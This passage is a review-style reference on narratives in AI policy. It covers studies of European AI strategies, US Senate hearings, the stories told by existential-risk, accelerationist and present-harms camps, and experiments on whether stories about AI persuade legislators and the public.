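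The researchers also measured the tone of each sentence with VADER, a program that scores text as positive, neutral or negative. Most sentences were neutral or positive. Austria and Iceland had more negative sentences than most. Iceland put its warnings near the beginning, while Germany put its emotional language later. The scores need careful interpretation because VADER was built for social media posts and relies on a word list, so it can score a dry sentence about "risk" and "harm" as negative. Bucher and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not exactly match the emotions they found by reading, and that the scores cannot measure what readers felt.

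In *Policy and Regulation Narratives of Artificial Intelligence*, Richet, Dutot and colleagues (2025) used computational analysis to study 936 national and regional policies from 70 countries or regions. They found three dimensions of government discourse and derived from them three "symbolic strategic orientations", or ways in which governments present their approach to AI. Their collection is more useful than 22 European texts for comparing governments around the world. But a symbolic orientation describes a government's general stance, so it cannot be counted alongside the heroes and plots that Goldmann coded.

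### Who supplied the story in the US Senate?

The studies of AI strategies treat the government as the narrator, whereas Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examines whether the government got its story from others. Leach analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight, which a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and grouped the statements into themes. Three beliefs recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it so that American values prevail. Leach argues that senators adopted these beliefs from the technology industry, and that stricter regulation then looked impossible or un-American.

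At the first hearing, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's qualification.

Other examples fit less well. Leach quotes William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Senator Chris Coons likewise warned about Chinese values in AI four hearings before Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia cautioned against the "Chinese model". The senators may have heard these ideas from lobbyists or earlier witnesses, or they may already have held them, as seems likely with the fear of China.

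Leach also writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels eight of them only as industry. Five more had past or partial ties to it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a public call to pause the training of the most powerful systems. Industry was well represented, but Leach makes a stronger case about who was absent. No witness spoke for a trade union or for people living near data centres, so the hearings included few people who might have told a story with a different victim.

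### Do governments cast themselves as heroes?

The evidence partly supports this. "Enabler", "leader" and "regulator" all describe somebody who makes things better. The Commission called the EU a champion, and the British government was coded as a hero in the Downing Street statement. The story of control told in the European Parliament also requires someone to exercise that control.

But governments often share the role of hero with others. In the Commission's early documents, the hero is AI, and the EU's job is to guide it. National strategies give much of the work to people outside government. Finland tells designers to make AI secure, and Slovakia tells entrepreneurs to use their data better. Some governments also admit failure. Belgium's strategy says that "our country as a whole has failed to follow suit", and Spain's describes the country's investment in technology as insufficient.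 These admissions may still help cast the government as the hero, because a country that has fallen behind needs rescuing and the strategy offers a way to do it.

The kind of document also affects what coders find. A strategy sets out what a government will do, so a coder will nearly always find the government acting for the public good. The same is probably true of strategies for railways or fisheries. To learn whether AI strategies portray governments as more heroic than other strategies do, researchers would have to code both with the same codebook. None of the studies described here makes that comparison.

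The villains are probably more revealing, because the harms that Bucher and her co-authors quote often have no culprit. Finland's strategy mentions a "threat of large-scale unemployment", and Belgium's describes recruiting software that favours men, but neither passage describes a company deciding to do anything wrong. Elsewhere the danger is that other countries will win the race. A government that wants to attract AI companies has an obvious reason not to cast them as villains. Because they name few villains, many strategies would get a devil-angel score close to +1.

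### Does the story predict what a government does?

Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) argue in *How national narratives drive AI policy* that the United States, China and the EU regulate AI differently partly because each has a different story about its people's identity and the government's role in technology. They think economic interests and technical disagreements only partly explain the differences. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, goes further and calls stories "central drivers" of AI law across borders.

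To test such a claim, a researcher has to measure the story separately from the policy. If the evidence for America's story is an American policy document, the two are bound to match. A policy decision can also produce the story, since a government that has already decided to subsidise AI will naturally publish a strategy full of opportunities.

Similar stories cannot explain different policies, either. Bucher and her co-authors found much the same emotional repertoire across Europe, so any later differences between European governments' policies must have another cause. Yang and colleagues may still be right about the larger contrast between the United States, China and the EU. But with only three cases, which also differ in political system, industry and law, it is very hard to tell how much of the contrast is due to the story.

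Even within a single document, a government's stated values may not match its plans. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) reports that 85 per cent of the national strategies it covers list ethical or responsible AI as an objective, while 60 per cent list the development of a regulatory framework. At least a quarter of the strategies therefore endorse responsible AI without making regulation an objective. Some of those governments may have preferred voluntary standards, but ethical language in a strategy is not a reliable sign that new law will follow. The review *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) concludes that policy texts are a more reliable guide to intentions than to implementation or social outcomes.

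Bareis and Katzenbach's *Talking AI into Being* calls the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany a hybrid of policy and discourse, because they allocate resources and set rules as well as describe a future. A strategy that announces a budget probably does predict spending, but a reader could learn as much from the budget alone.

Chueri and Törnberg offer the best, though limited, evidence of a link between how speakers describe AI and which policies they ask for. Speakers who called AI a threat to work mostly asked for regulation, and those who called it an opportunity overwhelmingly asked for investment. One can therefore often predict the remedy from the diagnosis in the same speech, but not whether the speaker's party later voted for that remedy or whether it passed.

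A proper test would code the strategies first and then record the laws and spending of the following years. Knowing a strategy's story would have to make predictions more accurate than they would be from other facts alone, such as the size of the country's AI industry and which parties were in power. Bucher and her co-authors suggest a similar future study of whether a strategy's emotional tone is associated with later investments or regulation. Their 22 strategies would be a good place to start, since the newest dates from February 2020 and the governments have had more than six years to act on them.

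## What do studies of AI risk stories find, and do such stories persuade?

Governments name few villains in their AI strategies, while people who argue about AI risk name many but disagree about who they are. These rival stories have been described with methods other than the NPF. Researchers have also run experiments on legislators and the public to test whether stories about AI change what people do or believe.

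### The competing stories

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three camps. People worried about existential risk think advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. Critical AI scholars care most about existing harms, such as biased software, surveillance and exploited labour.

Oldenburg and Papyshev read one manifesto-like text from each camp. For existential risk they chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt or strictly limit work on superhuman AI. The accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the third is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses, what role science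 and technology play, and how much people can still change. Their study is a discourse analysis of sociotechnical imaginaries, so they did not code heroes or plots. The table adds such a coding. It is this reference's own reading of their quotations and summaries, and no second coder has checked it.

| Camp | Hero | Villain | Victim | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (MIRI) | Governments that act together in time | Misaligned superhuman AI; the labs building it | All of humanity | Create a global "off switch" for AI development |
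| Accelerationism (Andreessen) | "Builders", meaning entrepreneurs and technologists | Regulators and sceptics | Everyone who would gain from faster growth | Build more, and leave markets free |
| Present harms (DAIR) | Communities and the researchers who work with them | Powerful institutions that put market demand before people's needs | Marginalised communities | Let communities shape research, and refuse to build harmful systems |

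Some of these labels are debatable. Andreessen only implies who the victims are. MIRI's story needs separate codes for the AI that does the harm and the labs responsible for it. DAIR's victims are also among its heroes, so a codebook would have to let the same group fill both roles. Andreessen's villain, the regulator, is close to being the hero of the story of control told in the European Parliament.

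Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that each of the three camps treats the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its remedy. MIRI expects extinction, Andreessen expects abundance if nobody interferes, and DAIR expects deeper inequality. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this narrows the options policymakers consider. They would rather have governments record what AI systems actually do, test rules on a small scale and revise them.

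The word "unless" weakens this finding, because anyone who warns that disaster will follow unless governments act is also saying that governments can prevent it. Most manifestos make this kind of warning, since a call to action needs a bad outcome to avert. Three manifestos are therefore weak evidence that the camps are fatalistic. The proposed alternative also conflicts with MIRI's central claim. If humans lose control of AI permanently, nobody will be able to revise the rules afterwards. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this objection and point to nuclear safety, where regulators learned from accidents, but they leave open whether the comparison holds.

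Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, add a fourth story to the same three. According to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), this is a "balanced risks" narrative, whose supporters want policies that deal with existential and immediate risks together. The article by Gilardi and colleagues is an opinion piece, so its list of four is better treated as a proposal than as the result of coding a sample of texts. The Hertie School reports that they warn that dominant narratives can skew policy agendas and research priorities, and call for empirical work on these effects.

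Researchers analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published by popular English-language news sites in the twelve months around ChatGPT's launch. They used frame semantics, an approach from linguistics in which a word like "threaten" calls up a scene with set roles, such as the one who threatens and the one in danger. In the six months after the launch, media attention to AI rose tenfold from a level that was already historically high. Experts and political leaders became more prominent in the coverage, and AI became more closely associated with danger. The kinds of threat and the human qualities that writers ascribed to AI also changed.

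Like the NPF, frame semantics is a way to study who does what to whom, but it covers one sentence at a time. Journalists apparently became more alarmed after ChatGPT's release, while stories in the European Parliament barely changed and politicians there went on saying that they could manage the problem, though the two studies measured different things.

### What should make a story persuasive?

None of this shows whether readers believe the stories. The NPF addresses that question with five hypotheses about individuals. Shanahan and colleagues list the hypotheses and the studies that tested them. The examples in the table are invented.

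| Hypothesis | What it predicts | Example about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A story persuades more the further it departs from what the reader expects | The head of an AI company asks for strict regulation |
| Narrative transportation | It persuades more when readers feel drawn into its world | A column follows one misdiagnosed patient through a hospital |
| Congruence | It persuades more when it fits the reader's beliefs | A reader who distrusts the state learns that private auditors can make AI safe |
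| Narrator trust | It persuades more when readers trust the narrator | Nurses hear the story from their own union |
| Power of characters | Heroes, villains and victims influence opinion more than scientific or technical information does | A wrongly arrested man affects readers more than a table of error rates |

A story can fit its audience's beliefs (congruence) while defying their expectations (breach). Shanahan and colleagues imagine a business owner who believes in free markets and expects environmentalists to cast business as the villain. An environmentalist instead tells the owner a story in which business is the hero and competition protects nature.

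Experiments largely support both hypotheses. Stories that fitted people's beliefs strengthened the opinions they already had, and stories that broke with expectations moved people towards the narrator's view. But a researcher could explain almost any successful story afterwards as either fitting or surprising. To keep the hypotheses "clear enough to be wrong", researchers have to say beforehand what a given reader believes and expects.

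The best-known tests of how characters influence readers are Michael Jones's experiments on climate change. Participants read different stories about it and reported how they felt about the characters. They tended to like the heroes more than the other characters, whatever their previous views. The more they liked the hero, the more likely they were to believe that climate change was real and threatened them, to be willing to act, and to support the policy in the story. A later study in Norway had similar results. Jones also found that people who could picture the story more vividly liked its hero more, which connects transportation to characters.

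Jones randomly assigned the stories people read, but could not assign how much they liked the hero. Someone who already favours a climate policy will probably like the character who promotes it, so the link between liking the hero and agreeing with the policy is weaker evidence of persuasion than a randomised comparison would be. It also doesn't directly test whether characters persuade people more than technical information does, which would require comparing the two.

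There is less evidence on narrator trust. Shanahan and colleagues list one study, on American charter schools, in which people who trusted the narrator moved further towards the narrator's preferred policy, especially if the story also fitted their beliefs. Jones and colleagues describe a later climate experiment by Lybecker, McBeth and Sargent, who matched narrators to cultural cues that participants would recognise. How persuasive the story was depended substantially on who told it and how well that person matched the reader's outlook. This matters for AI because a warning may come from a company selling the technology, a former employee or a campaign group.

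In an experiment on Covid-19, Peterson, Zanocco and Smith-Walter gave people short stories that stressed either the problem or its solution. Fear stood out more than hope, and Democrats were more likely than others to prefer the frightening stories. But neither kind of story changed how likely people said they were to follow official health guidelines, presumably because most had already heard a great deal about the pandemic and made up their minds. Stories may persuade more on a subject that people have barely thought about, as AI policy was for many state legislators in 2021.

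### Emails to American legislators

In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff tested stories about AI on legislators. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages, which combined three kinds of content with two ways of framing the issue.

Some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China or the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others provided expert information, with neutral facts about AI and a link to a fact sheet. The control emails had only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each kind, some emails stressed economic and technological competition and others stressed ethics. All the emails invited the office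 to a webinar on AI for state legislators that December.

Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic framings also did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices in better-resourced legislatures responded more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

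These percentages are relative to the control group, so they don't show how many offices responded. If, for example, 3 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, an increase of 34 per cent would mean about 4 in 100. Even that increase could be worthwhile for a think tank, since emails cost almost nothing.

The result gives little support to the claim that characters influence people more than technical information does, since stories had no clear advantage over expert information. That comparison is a better test of storytelling than the comparison with the control group. The control emails described the sender, whereas the stories and the expert information both gave legislators something substantial to read about AI. The gain over the control group may therefore come from useful content, whether or not that content is a story.

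The experiment used clicks to measure attention, which matters because legislators can't act on an issue they never look at, but it did not measure whether anyone's position changed. An aide may have opened the link, or a legislator may have clicked to prepare an argument against the think tank. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could even reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. An advocate who judged such a campaign by its clicks might never notice that it had reduced support.

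Stories do slightly better in studies of emails on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails about substance use. The recipients were federal and state policymakers whom the researchers had already identified as champions of the issue. Adding a personal story to a fact sheet is a different test from replacing the fact sheet with a story, and people who already care about a subject may respond differently from the legislators whom Schiff and Schiff contacted.

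Timing is another reason for caution. Schiff and Schiff sent their emails about a year before ChatGPT appeared, when many legislators had little reason to have an opinion on AI. Legislators today receive far more messages about AI, and many have used it themselves. Schiff and Schiff found that legislators in less experienced states responded more, which suggests that such emails may have less effect now.

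### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that stories about extinction do harm even if they persuade people, because they draw attention away from biased decisions, deepfake pornography and other damage that AI already does. These critics say the distraction suits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

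The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

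Headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm, perhaps because alarm about one danger spilled over to the other.

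One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, some effects will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the estimate was 0.11 points in the other direction, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points. That makes a real drop of 0.42 points unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

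Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equal in impact. This is odd, since human extinction would be vastly worse than a biased hiring program. A ten-point scale may be too short to show the difference, or people may have found extinction too remote to judge. The ratings also date from 2024, and AI has become far more capable since then.

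The experiments make it unlikely that a few headlines about extinction stop readers from caring about present harms. They don't show what happens over years of coverage, or inside institutions. A reader can easily worry about both extinction and present harms, but a regulator with ten staff has to decide what they will work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's findings with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

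Applied to institutions, the distraction argument also assumes that talk of existential risk makes politicians focus on the future and that this focus takes effort away from present problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds these assumptions largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and in some cases has grown. This is a fair response to the claim that policymakers have forgotten present harms, but it doesn't quite address the possibility that attention to those harms would have grown faster without the talk of extinction. To test that, researchers would need to compare similar agencies or funders that had been exposed to such talk to different degrees.

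Stories about extinction may also fail to move people to act. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a research group that studies social movements, published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. The lab scored each harm by how willing people were to act on it. Environmental damage came top with 100, job losses scored 58, and human extinction came last with 14. The scores appear to be relative, so 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.
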